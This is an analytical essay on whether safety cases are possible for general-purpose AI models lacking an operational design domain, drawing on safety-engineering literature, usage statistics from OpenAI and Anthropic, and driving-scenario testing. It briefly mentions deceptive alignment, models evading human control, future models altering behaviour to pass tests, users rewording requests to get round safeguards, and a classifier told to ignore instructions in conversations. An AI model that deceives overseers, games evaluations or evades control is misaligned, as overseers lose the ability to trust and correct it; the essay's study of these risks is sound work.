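Some tools are so general that their makers barely state a purpose, and few people object. A kitchen knife can cut vegetables, string and cardboard, and it can injure people, but the manufacturer doesn't write a safety case for each use. The knife does nothing until somebody picks it up, everyone except very young children understands what it does, and the person holding it is responsible for the result. Lawmakers still set some limits, such as banning shops in England and Wales from selling kitchen knives to anyone under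 18.

Spreadsheets are harder to defend because their mistakes are harder to see. In autumn 2020, Public Health England left nearly 16,000 positive Covid-19 tests out of its daily figures because it loaded results into an old spreadsheet format that ran out of rows. Contact tracers got those cases late. The blame fell on the agency and the government, and hardly anyone suggested that Microsoft should have assessed its spreadsheet for use in an epidemic. The row limit was publicly known, and the software had behaved as designed. Users can also open any cell and read the formula, which gives the same answer every time. When a lot depends on the answer, someone other than the software company has to check it. For example, a drug manufacturer that uses a spreadsheet to decide whether a batch is fit for sale has to validate that particular spreadsheet.

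The personal computer is the closest of these tools to a general-purpose model, since it will run almost any program. People accept it without a defined operational domain partly because the law can regulate the program instead. An office PC is not a medical device, but software sold to diagnose heart disease on that PC is, and the company selling it has to show that it works. Suppliers of general software have sometimes excluded particular uses. For years, Sun Microsystems stated in its licence for the programming language Java that the software was not designed or intended for operating a nuclear facility.

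Society tolerates these tools because they do little on their own, people can understand what they do, and a user or the maker of a specific product is there to take responsibility. This is an explanation after the fact, since nobody set these conditions as requirements. A tool can also meet all three and still cause serious trouble, as the spreadsheet has.

How closely a general-purpose model meets these conditions depends on how people use it. A chatbot that drafts a retirement poem comes about as close as a spreadsheet does, because someone reads the poem before the party and can tell whether it is any good. Someone who asks about a blood test may be unable to judge the answer, and can't check how the model reached it as they could check a formula in a spreadsheet. A model that a company allows to run commands on its computers overnight also acts on its own, with nobody watching when something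 goes wrong.

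## The argument that a general-purpose model cannot be shown safe without a domain

Nobody asks Microsoft for a safety case before it sells a spreadsheet. Developers of general-purpose models are starting to promise them. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in the safety frameworks they follow for their most advanced models. Some safety engineers doubt that anyone can write a proper one for a model that people may use for anything. Their argument has four steps:

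1. Safety belongs to a system in a context.
2. A safety case must therefore state that context.
3. Developers supply a general-purpose model for contexts that nobody has listed.
4. So no safety case for the model as such can be complete.

Two researchers, Heidy Khlaaf and Roel Dobbe, have made versions of this argument, though neither sets it out in these steps.

### How far each step holds

Safety engineers ordinarily treat safety as a property of a system in its context. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, supports this view by distinguishing safety from reliability, meaning how consistently a part does its job. A facial recognition system can be highly accurate and still do grave harm if the people running it want to marginalise a group. An AI model that forecasts the weather for airlines is sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get live measurements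 and train for sudden changes. Testers can measure reliability on the model alone, but safety also depends on everything around the model, including the people and their instructions. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), even the meaning of safety varies with the domain, from safe movement in robotics to reliable inference in healthcare.

By definition, a safety case must state its context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how much engineers traditionally rely on that context. In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, they design to a precise specification, identify hazards systematically, and expect the same input to produce the same output. Once they have validated the system, the safety argument changes little until the next design change. These practices all assume a written statement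 of what the system is for.

To "state the context" can mean listing the uses or operating conditions, as a carmaker does, or describing who may use the system and on what terms, whatever they then do with it. Much of the disagreement is over which of these a safety case needs.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers supply these models for contexts they have not listed. But this results from how companies sell the models, and they could sell them differently.

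The conclusion is too easy to reach if "complete" means that nothing is missing. By that standard, an automated car has no complete safety case either, because nobody has a method for showing that its operational design domain (ODD) leaves nothing out. Anyone making the argument has to show that a general-purpose model is in a worse position than the car.

### Khlaaf and the missing domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) objected to audits that measure a model's general properties without considering the conditions it will work in. She argued that the lack of an operational design domain (ODD) made it "intractable" to evaluate the risk and safety of models such as GPT-3 and Google's Bard, because they had so many applications and each brought its own risks. She also argued that without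 an ODD, designers and deployers could not tell when a system had moved beyond the conditions in which it behaves as intended.

One of her examples shows the difficulty, perhaps unintentionally. To explain the difference between a hazard and a risk, she gives a sample entry for a language model that produces text biased against some groups. She rates the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as "occasional", which covers anything between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The entry doesn't include what the model is used for, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify either rating without that information. A biased phrase in a birthday greeting may embarrass someone, while the same bias in a model that ranks 5,000 job applications could keep many people from getting an interview.

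Khlaaf compares assessing a general-purpose model with type certification in aviation. Regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She therefore thinks it is unproductive and contrary to established safety practice to assume that evaluators must first work out how to assess a general model for every conceivable task.

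The comparison supports her in that a regulator approves one aircraft design at a time, with limits such as a maximum weight and speed. But the approval doesn't list everything the aircraft may be used for. The owner of a certified light aircraft can give flying lessons in it, photograph farms or fly to the seaside, because the air puts much the same loads on the wings each time. So engineers can do without a full list of purposes if they can find limits that matter for all of them. It is much less clear what those limits would be for a language model.

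Khlaaf's remedy is an ODD for AI systems, with categories set out in her taxonomy, and a separate risk assessment for each intended use. For each application, an assessor works through the categories to find hazards, rates each hazard by probability and severity, proposes controls, and repeats the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

Two of Khlaaf's three sample hazards come from single-purpose systems: a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin, and a car's planning software in which a calculation error causes uncontrolled acceleration. She doesn't show the method working on a chatbot. She also leaves aside how to estimate likelihood, which would remain an open problem even with a perfectly defined domain, because the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns.

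"Intractable" refers to the amount of work, so a developer with enough money and assessors might still be able to cover a great many uses one by one.

### Dobbe's oxymoron

Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, goes further. His response to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, in which 96 experts reviewed the risks of general-purpose AI, has a conclusion headed "'Safe General-Purpose AI' is an oxymoron". He follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in holding that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the context in which it operates. Developers usually train a general model and then add filters and corrective training, which Dobbe thinks may make the model's output more reliable but can't support a claim of safety. He argues that engineers have to set safety requirements for the whole system in use and then work down to the model.

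Dobbe also applies Leveson's "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limits like the strength of steel, so people keep adding to it until nobody fully understands what it should or shouldn't do. He sees generative AI as the extreme case. He expects the problem to worsen when firms build products on somebody else's model, because the people who made the software are then further from those who understand the work it is for.

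He claims less in his text than in his heading. He asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers, "In some ways, yes." He suggests that in many safety-critical settings it may be more logical to build something simpler, but this advice doesn't cover uses that aren't safety-critical, such as writing a retirement poem.

The heading is also stronger than his premise justifies. If safety belongs to the whole system, a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, and his fallible weather model is part of a system that works. His premise implies that nobody can show that a model is safe in isolation, not that it is dangerous. The argument from flexibility could show danger, but it concerns how hard the software is to understand, so it would apply equally to an opaque model built for one task.

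### Four kinds of unbounded use

Khlaaf's objection is mainly about the number of uses. People who call a general-purpose model's uses unbounded may mean any of four things, and a written domain would help with some more than others.

The large number of uses is the easiest problem to deal with. A developer with a list of 10,000 tasks could assess the most dangerous first and work down the list until its budget ran out.

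Unlisted uses are harder because testing can't cover a task nobody has thought of. The driving software that allowed hiking trails because its list of exclusions didn't mention them had the same problem, even though its range of possibilities was much smaller. The developer may find out about a new use only after somebody has tried it.

Some people choose a use because it is harmful. A person who wants help breaking into a company's network may try 50 wordings until one works, whereas rain affects a car's cameras without intent. Testers therefore can't judge a request's importance by how common it is. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects a system from hostile people. Someone who uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards to hurt others creates both a safety and a security problem. Khlaaf would treat the attack as one hazard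 within a wider safety assessment.

The fourth meaning concerns what the model does, even when one honest user makes one ordinary request. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as other programs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the agent OpenClaw as general-purpose, partly because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet. Someone who asks such an agent to tidy a folder has stated the use exactly, but the agent might move files, delete them or install a program, and the result of each action influences the next.

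| What is unbounded | Example | What a written domain would do |
|---|---|---|
| The number of uses | 10,000 known tasks | Lets assessors divide up the work, at a cost |
| The list of uses | A request that nobody foresaw | Puts the request out of bounds, if somebody can detect it |
| The intentions of users | A disguised request for an attack program | Forbids the request, but the user has reason to hide it |
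| The model's actions | Tidying a folder by deleting files | Little, unless it also limits the tools |

Even with a good operational design domain (ODD), a developer would still have to address hostile users and the model's use of tools. A car's ODD covers little of either, because road conditions are not deliberately hostile and a lane keeping system can only steer, brake and accelerate.

### Describing access instead of uses

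Buhl and colleagues accept that a safety case must state its context, but they deny that this means listing uses. Their sample scope describes a general release.

They would put more into the scope than the terms of access. It might include an expiry date, perhaps after two years, and a list of the changes that would require a new version. It might also rule out some uses, such as medical diagnosis, in which case the developer may have to explain how it will prevent them. Otherwise, a developer could deal with any awkward use by excluding it in the small print.

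Even with these additions, the hazard analysis for a general release has very little to start from. Buhl and colleagues concede that assessing every possible risk scenario individually is "virtually impossible", and that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead. They hope that better methods will allow a broad scope, because wider use brings more benefits and revenue. Their reply establishes that a safety case can have a broad scope, but leaves open whether anyone can support such a case with evidence.

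The broad scope is plausible because they cover only catastrophic risks. Their sample safety case defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Nobody could check whether a model stays below that threshold by watching it in use, so the case would have to rely on argument and indirect evidence.

Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the recent work on AI safety cases, but their own example similarly doesn't specify a task for the system. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument under that claim addresses two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each danger, it covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

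Both examples put the boundary around harms instead of uses. A developer can defend that boundary without knowing what people will ask for, so it is a real alternative to a domain. But somebody has to choose the harms. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when it could cost billions of dollars, and who would decide. They also point out that a model that flatters its users could do psychological harm well short of a catastrophe. Neither safety case covers someone who misreads a blood test because of a chatbot's mistake.

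### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use "downstream" safety to mean assessing a system in its context of use. "Upstream" safety is the work that AI developers do on the model itself, such as testing whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. People who work upstream in effect hold that some of safety does not depend on context.

McDermid and colleagues make a weaker claim. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets a threshold for models that can acquire resources to run more copies of themselves. They observe that this ability could be harmful, merely use up computing power on pictures of cats, or help to find signs of cancer. In traditional safety engineering, they argue, nobody could assess its risk or benefit outside an application. They would compare it to what aircraft engineers call a "particular risk", such as an engine that bursts and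 cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

They do reject the assumption that one safety case has to cover everything. They sketch a modular one, in which the developer uses test evidence to argue about the general model's capabilities and safeguards. Separate arguments cover a model trained for a particular purpose, the whole system it belongs to, and ethical questions such as fairness and privacy. A voyage-planning company could then use the developer's argument as part of its own safety case.

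In a hazard and operability study, an established safety method, engineers take a system's intended function and consider what happens if the system deviates from it. For a syringe pump, the guide words would lead them to consider no drug, too much drug and the wrong drug. This works because everyone knows what the pump should deliver. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that extending the method to general-purpose models is speculative, partly because it is much harder to say what such a model is deviating from.

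A developer can warn that its model performs poorly on unfamiliar data, but someone else still has to work out whether that makes a self-driving car dangerous when it crosses from France into Germany, where road signs may differ in size or meaning. The warning may also go out of date. Lee and colleagues note that the company maintaining a model may update it outside the control of firms that have built products on it, so the model in use may no longer be the one those firms assessed.

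The gap is bigger when people use the model directly. McDermid and colleagues distinguish direct use from products that a company derives from a general model, and they look for a link between upstream and downstream safety only in the derived products. The voyage-planning company can write the missing downstream argument. For a general chatbot, only the company that runs it can do so, and that company is often the developer. The division of labour answers the four-step argument for specific products but not for general chatbots.

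### Inability arguments

An inability argument claims that a model cannot cause a particular harm in any realistic setting. It is one of four types of argument that Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 for showing that advanced AI is safe. It doesn't need a list of uses because it covers all of them. Kelly is right that nobody can show a house brick to be safe without a context, but one can show that it won't explode in any realistic setting.

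Buhl and colleagues explain how a developer would build such an argument. Experts choose the harms and work out which capabilities a model would need to cause them. They then set thresholds, called red lines, and testers check that the model is below each one. In Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, the margin for later improvements covers, among other things, a year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software.

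The evidence is weaker than the form of the argument suggests. McDermid and colleagues point out that the evidence depends on the testers' skill, and they doubt that it can be very strong unless somebody understands how a model with millions or billions of parameters works internally. Buhl and colleagues add that future systems might change their behaviour to pass a test.

An argument from inability also fails for mistakes, because it only works for harms that take skill, such as designing a weapon. A model misexplains a blood test because it isn't good enough, so showing that it lacks ability would weaken the case that it is safe.

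Even so, a capability threshold serves some of the same purposes as a domain. It limits the hazard analysis to particular harms, so testers know what to look for. Crossing it can trigger new precautions, as leaving a motorway triggers a request for the driver to take over. Unlike a car's domain, though, a threshold doesn't let the system check its situation during use, and it doesn't divide responsibility with a user or deployer.

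The argument also gets weaker as models improve. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws, even in well-defended systems, and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI can hardly argue that such a model is unable to help with a serious cyberattack.

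Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, when it was run without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and had not crossed the threshold. These are OpenAI's own results. A company has little obvious reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to take more precautions, except perhaps to advertise the model's abilities. Sol's score suggests that a model below a threshold may still do a good deal of harm.

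An inability argument, which claims that a model can't cause a particular harm, can fail for cybersecurity and still hold for other harms. If it fails for cybersecurity, the developer has to turn to one of the other types of argument, which Clymer and colleagues call control, trustworthiness and deference.

A control argument is a claim that safeguards prevent the harm. The Indian Express reports that the broadly released version of Astra will help with secure code review but refuse more advanced requests, such as a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited. Whether that is the right limit depends on who is asking, because a maintainer may need the demonstration to understand what to fix, while a criminal could use it to break in.

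A trustworthiness argument is an argument that the model could do harm but reliably behaves as intended. If established, it would cover every use at once, as an inability argument would. Khlaaf objects that a system can behave as intended and still be unsafe. For example, a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn might do so exactly as specified and still force another driver to brake hard. It therefore needs a separate safety requirement, such as a limit on how sharply other road users have to slow down. She derives that limit from what happens on roads, and a general-purpose model has no equivalent setting from which to derive one.

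A deference argument relies on another AI system's assessment that the model is safe. McDermid and colleagues find this "highly questionable", since two models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots.

### The part of the conclusion that survives

The four-step argument is that developers can't show a general-purpose model is acceptably safe for whatever people decide to do with it. For any harm that depends on the use, they need a domain or something that serves the same purpose. The argument doesn't show that the model is unsafe, and developers can still write useful safety cases. They can argue that the model is incapable of a particular harm for as long as that is true, and a deployer can argue that a particular product is safe in a stated use.

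This conclusion assumes that companies will keep supplying models for uses they haven't listed. If they do, the conclusion will probably apply to more harms as models become more capable. For example, a developer whose model is too weak to attack a well-defended network doesn't need to know who is asking it about security flaws. Once the model can carry out such an attack, the developer needs to know who is asking, why, and which computers the model can reach.

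## What records of use show about how models are used

A developer that can't list in advance what people will do with its model could release the model and see how they use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on what people ask their assistants to do. If the figures are good enough, a developer might use them to define a domain, much as Musa's testers took the probabilities in an operational profile from earlier releases of a program.

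A domain derived from usage records would differ from a car's operational design domain, because the records describe actual operating conditions, including uses that the model handles badly. Someone would still have to decide which of those uses to support.

### How a conversation becomes a category

The most detailed public account of the method comes from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations that people had on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and took one message from each. To avoid reading the messages themselves, they used language models in four steps:

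1. A tool strips names and other personal details from the message.
2. A classifier, which is a language model with written instructions, receives the message and some of the conversation before it.
3. The classifier picks a label from a fixed list. One classifier decides whether the message is probably part of someone's job. Others choose a topic, a type of request, or a work activity from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.
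4. The researchers receive the labels without the messages and add them up.

The instructions for the work classifier give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work use. They also tell the classifier not to follow any instructions in the conversation, because it might otherwise rewrite the complaint instead of labelling it.

If someone asks what a low iron reading in a blood test means, a careful person could classify the question under either of two entries in the topic list: specific information, which counts as "seeking information", or health, fitness, beauty or self-care, which counts as "practical guidance". Neither label records whether the user is ill or is going to see a doctor.

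Anthropic's tool Clio analyses chats without a fixed list of topics. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such tools, describes Clio's main stages. A language model writes a short description of what the user wanted, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarises each cluster. Clio drops clusters with few chats or users (fewer than 50 chats, for example), and another model grades each remaining summary from 1 to 5 for privacy. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that personal details could still slip through if several stages fail together, and that a summary could expose something sensitive about a whole community.

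A developer who sorts uses by a fixed list can count only those that somebody thought of, and the rest go under "other". Clustering, as in Clio, can reveal a use that nobody expected if enough people share it, so it is the better approach for developers worried about unlisted uses.

### What the companies found

OpenAI has turned the 2025 study into a regular publication called Signals. The October 2026 version uses the same instructions to classify a million messages a month, from July 2024 to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers all 24 of its files. The table combines Rijo's figures with Search Engine Journal's figures for seeking information, from *ChatGPT Data*. The last row is the remainder after subtraction.

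| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (advice, tutoring, ideas, health) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Self-expression, other and unclear | 7.6% | 16.9% |

Over the same period, the share of messages related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%.

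Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on the use of its assistant, Claude. The June 2026 edition classified conversations by what Claude produced (Anthropic, 2026). It identified an output in 93% of conversations in the chat assistant and in Cowork, a related product for longer tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

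Businesses also send requests to Claude from their own software, through a connection called an API. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026), which studied use in November 2025, covered these requests. According to *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*, an article on the news site iAfrica, Anthropic analysed a million consumer conversations and a million business requests. The ten most common tasks made up nearly a quarter of the consumer conversations and almost a third of the business requests.

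Microsoft's study *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Bing Copilot assistant by O*NET work activity to estimate which occupations AI could help with or take over.

Before companies released such figures, researchers depended on public collections of chats such as WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies OpenAI's classifiers to the Australian part of WildChat.

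### Why the shares differ

Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming. They contrast this with an earlier Anthropic study, in which programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the ChatGPT figure includes messages unrelated to work. In June 2025, 27% of ChatGPT messages were work-related, so even if every programming message was for work, programming made up at most about 16% of work messages. Claude's share was still about twice as high, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute partly to its different users.

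Records of use also depend on which products they cover. OpenAI excludes business accounts and Codex, its programming agent, from Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that its figures probably understate business and technical use as a result. The steep fall in technical help might partly reflect programmers moving to Codex, where Signals does not count their use.

Users of a single product differ too. In *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?*, a Slovak blog post based on the Signals files, Mikolaj reports that 24.7% of messages worldwide on the free plan were for work in September 2026, compared with 68.1% on Pro, the most expensive plan.

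Researchers also define work differently. OpenAI's classifier has two options, work and not work, so a student's essay will usually count as not work. Anthropic has a separate category for coursework. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) counts a PhD student's research as work, and even a personal website if it could improve the user's earnings.

Use appears more concentrated when it is sorted into fewer, broader categories, because the top ten then cover more of it. Search Engine Journal reports that the ten most common work activities averaged 51.1% of each country's classified work messages on ChatGPT in the third quarter of 2026. That looks far more concentrated than Claude's quarter or third, but OpenAI used a list of 165 activities, while Anthropic has used O*NET's much finer list of nearly 20,000 tasks.

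Results can differ even when the classifier has the same instructions. Signals puts seeking information at 18.3% of messages in June 2025, whereas Chatterji and colleagues put it at 24% by about the same time. Search Engine Journal found no explanation from OpenAI for the gap. Sampling may be part of the reason. Chatterji and colleagues took one message per conversation, which could give more weight to short chats, and people who look up a fact often stop after one question.

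Some labels are also unreliable. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its title with the OpenAI paper, compared its classifiers' labels with hand labels for 194 conversations. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The classifier for whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use scored 0.82, which is good. The classifier for the type of request scored 0.55. When it labelled a conversation as self-expression, it was right only 35% of the time.

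### A profile of the common uses

Despite these problems, the records are good enough to show what most people do. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up about 70% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026, so testers would not have to guess whether a chatbot's ability to write emails is worth testing. A tester with 10,000 test conversations could allocate about 2,800 to practical guidance and 2,100 to writing, then use the finer labels to divide them further.

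Estimating a failure rate from the results, as Musa did for a telephone service, would be harder for a general-purpose model. Faxes all place similar demands on the service, but the category of practical guidance includes both a question about stretching before a run and one about chest pain during it. A model could do well on a random selection of questions from the category and still do poorly on the ones that matter most.

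Failure is also harder to recognise. A call that doesn't connect has plainly failed, but somebody has to judge whether advice is right. Chatterji and colleagues rated answers using user feedback and a classifier of user satisfaction, but a user may be satisfied with a wrong explanation of a blood test.

Developers can't avoid this problem by building the profile from users' occupations. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) reports that, among more than 800,000 messages from American users, 43.5% of the occupation-specific messages concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's. OpenAI gives the example of a small-business owner reviewing a contract. A lawyer doing the same is more likely to notice a mistake.

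### Rare uses

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by autumn 2026, according to earlier reports repeated in *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If one in 10,000 of them uses it for a particular purpose, that is about 120,000 people.

The table shows what a sample like the one behind Signals would reveal about a use, depending on how rare the use is. It assumes that people who use ChatGPT for a given purpose account for the same share of messages as of users.

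| Share of use | People among 1.2 billion users | Messages expected in a sample of 1 million | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 million | 10,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 0.1 | 90% |

A use that doesn't appear in the sample may still be common in absolute terms. If a perfect classifier found no example in a million random messages, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about three in a million. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that people sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so the use could occur in almost 8,000 messages a day.

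Classifiers make mistakes, and these matter more for rare uses. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of messages about a use that accounts for one in 10,000, and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. A developer that knew the rate of false flags exactly could subtract them, but even a small mistake in that rate would throw off the estimate by far more than 90.

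Privacy protections then hide many of the rare uses that remain. If Clio drops clusters of fewer than 50 chats, a use must make up at least one in 20,000 chats to appear in results from a sample of a million. On a service the size of ChatGPT, that would hide a use shared by up to 60,000 people. OpenAI (2026) publishes Signals figures only for sufficiently large groups. According to the method notes for the first version, OpenAI puts rare work activities into a single "other" category and adds random noise to every count, so that nobody can work out whether a particular message was in the sample. The noise makes no practical difference to a count of 200,000 messages about writing, but it could hide a handful about something else.

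These protections are good for users, who would not want a company to publish a category with three people in it, but they also limit what outsiders can learn about rare uses from the published figures. The developer can search its full logs for a particular danger, as companies do to detect prohibited use, but it has to know what to look for.

### Frequency and danger

Chatterji and colleagues describe the share of ChatGPT messages about companionship or emotional matters as fairly small, with 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection. At June 2025 volumes, that is still about 50 million messages a day. If one in 10,000 came from someone in serious distress, ChatGPT would receive 5,000 such messages daily.

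American regulators were already concerned about this small category. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* notes that, a week before the study came out, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Economists studying ChatGPT's contribution to the economy can reasonably call 1.9% small, but safety engineers need to know how badly and how often conversations can go wrong, which a count of topics doesn't measure.

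As with Musa's telephone service, testers therefore can't allocate test cases by frequency alone. They could start with the severe hazards, which experts would have to list, and use the records to estimate how many people each could affect.

### Drift

General-purpose models and their mix of uses both change quickly, so a failure rate measured with an old usage profile soon goes out of date. A tester dividing 1,000 test cases according to the mix of uses would have assigned 20 to images and other media in July 2024 and 88 in September 2026.

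Developers cause some of this drift. OpenAI released a new image feature in April 2026, and media requests reached 7.8% of messages in the second quarter, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A developer can anticipate that kind of change and test the feature before release.

Drift also comes from existing users, who may start by asking about recipes and later ask about a pension. Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the share of work messages to changes in existing users' behavior, and less to the arrival of new users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people in a sample of new accounts had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried within six months of signing up.

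Use also changes with the time of year. Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. For the previous edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had sampled one week in February. A developer relying on that week would have underestimated how many people a mistake about tax could affect in April. Anthropic now samples continuously, which captures seasonal changes but can't capture uses that haven't started.

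### Agents and traffic from other software

When people chat with a model, their messages record a good deal of what they want, but agents need far fewer messages. Anthropic found that a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the typical Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, mostly because people delegated more of the same tasks.

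A label for the request or the output therefore leaves out much of what an agent did. If someone asks it to tidy a folder, the record might contain one prompt and one finished job, with no mention of the files it deleted. Developers could instead count actions, such as how often an agent deletes a file, installs a program or contacts another computer. That would be closer to Musa's list of operations, because an agent has a limited set of tools. But one common tool lets the agent run any command, and counting its uses would show little about what the commands do.

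API requests are difficult for a different reason, because the model's developer receives the text but may not know what product it comes from or who will see the answer. A request to summarise a patient's notes could come from a hospital's records system or from a student testing an idea. In the June edition, Anthropic included only API traffic that came to it directly, which leaves out customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service. Anthropic also expects AI systems to exchange more messages with each other, perhaps in ways that people or simple classifiers can't understand.

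### Who is missing from the records

Outsiders cannot verify most of these figures. OpenAI publishes its classifiers' instructions in full, so researchers can try them on other conversations, but nobody outside the company can check the labels they gave OpenAI's own data. Anthropic produces many of its measures by asking Claude questions about transcripts of its own conversations. If Claude misinterpreted a request, it may do so again when it classifies the conversation.

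The exclusions are a more serious problem for safety. Chatterji and colleagues left out users under 18, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. There were good privacy reasons for most of these exclusions. But someone planning a fraud has a reason to delete a conversation, and OpenAI may have banned people for exactly the uses a hazard analysis should cover. Teenagers are among the users a regulator looking at companion chatbots is most likely to worry about. The study can therefore describe ordinary adult use quite well but leave out many of the people at greatest risk or most likely to cause harm.

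Records of use can help with two of the five functions of a domain. They give the hazard analysis a list of common uses to start from, and they help testers decide how much attention each deserves. A system can't use them to check whether anyone has assessed the request it is handling, because requests are counted only afterwards. The records also don't establish what should happen at the domain's boundary, because they include everything people did without marking where the boundary is.

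Records of use don't divide responsibility either, because users don't agree to anything by appearing in them. But the records could make it harder for a developer to avoid responsibility. For example, OpenAI's list of topics includes health, so OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't foresee people asking ChatGPT about a blood test.

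## Whether text inputs can be described by parameters, as driving scenarios are

Records of use cover only what people have already asked. Engineers who test automated cars can also test situations that no car has yet encountered, because they describe traffic with numerical parameters that they can vary. If developers could describe requests to a language model in the same way, they could define the boundaries of a domain for text and measure how much of it their tests cover. In 2023, Khlaaf observed that nobody had extended the operational design domain (ODD) beyond roads and weather to AI systems in general. Several groups of researchers have since tried to find suitable parameters for text.

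### From a sentence to a test case

Driving engineers describe a situation at three levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) illustrates them with a car following a truck round a bend on a two-lane motorway.

A functional scenario describes the situation in words, using an agreed vocabulary so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as the lane width, the radius of the bend and the position of each vehicle, and gives each a range. Engineers can also specify how likely each value is and set conditions, such as the truck being ahead of the car. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value. Only a concrete scenario can become a test, and the tester must also specify how the car should behave.

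A cut-in is one of the critical situations in UN Regulation 157. The functional scenario is that another car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated car. In a simplified logical scenario, each car travels at 40 to 130 km/h, and the gap between them when the other car moves in is 10 to 100 metres. A tester who takes ten evenly spaced values for each of these three parameters gets 1,000 concrete scenarios.

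In one driving scenario, the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 70 km/h. The gap closes at 8.3 metres per second. The regulation's careful driver takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, which leaves 10.4 metres. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the driver matches the other car's speed within another 6.9 metres and avoids a crash, so the system should too. If the gap were 10 metres, less than half a metre would be left when braking started, and the driver would crash.

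### Covering a grid

Coverage is the share of the grid's cases that the tests include. A simulator can easily run all 1,000 cut-ins, but each new parameter multiplies the number of cases, and ten parameters with ten values each would give ten billion.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of cases by using a small set in which every pair of values occurs at least once. For the cut-in, 100 of the 1,000 combinations can cover every pair, because there are 300 pairs and each case contains three. According to *TestifAI* (2026), this approach assumes that most failures come from interactions among only a few factors. Testing pairs doesn't work well for the cut-in, because a crash depends on both speeds and the gap together. If the car failed in only one of the 1,000 combinations, the 100 tests would have a one in ten chance of including it.

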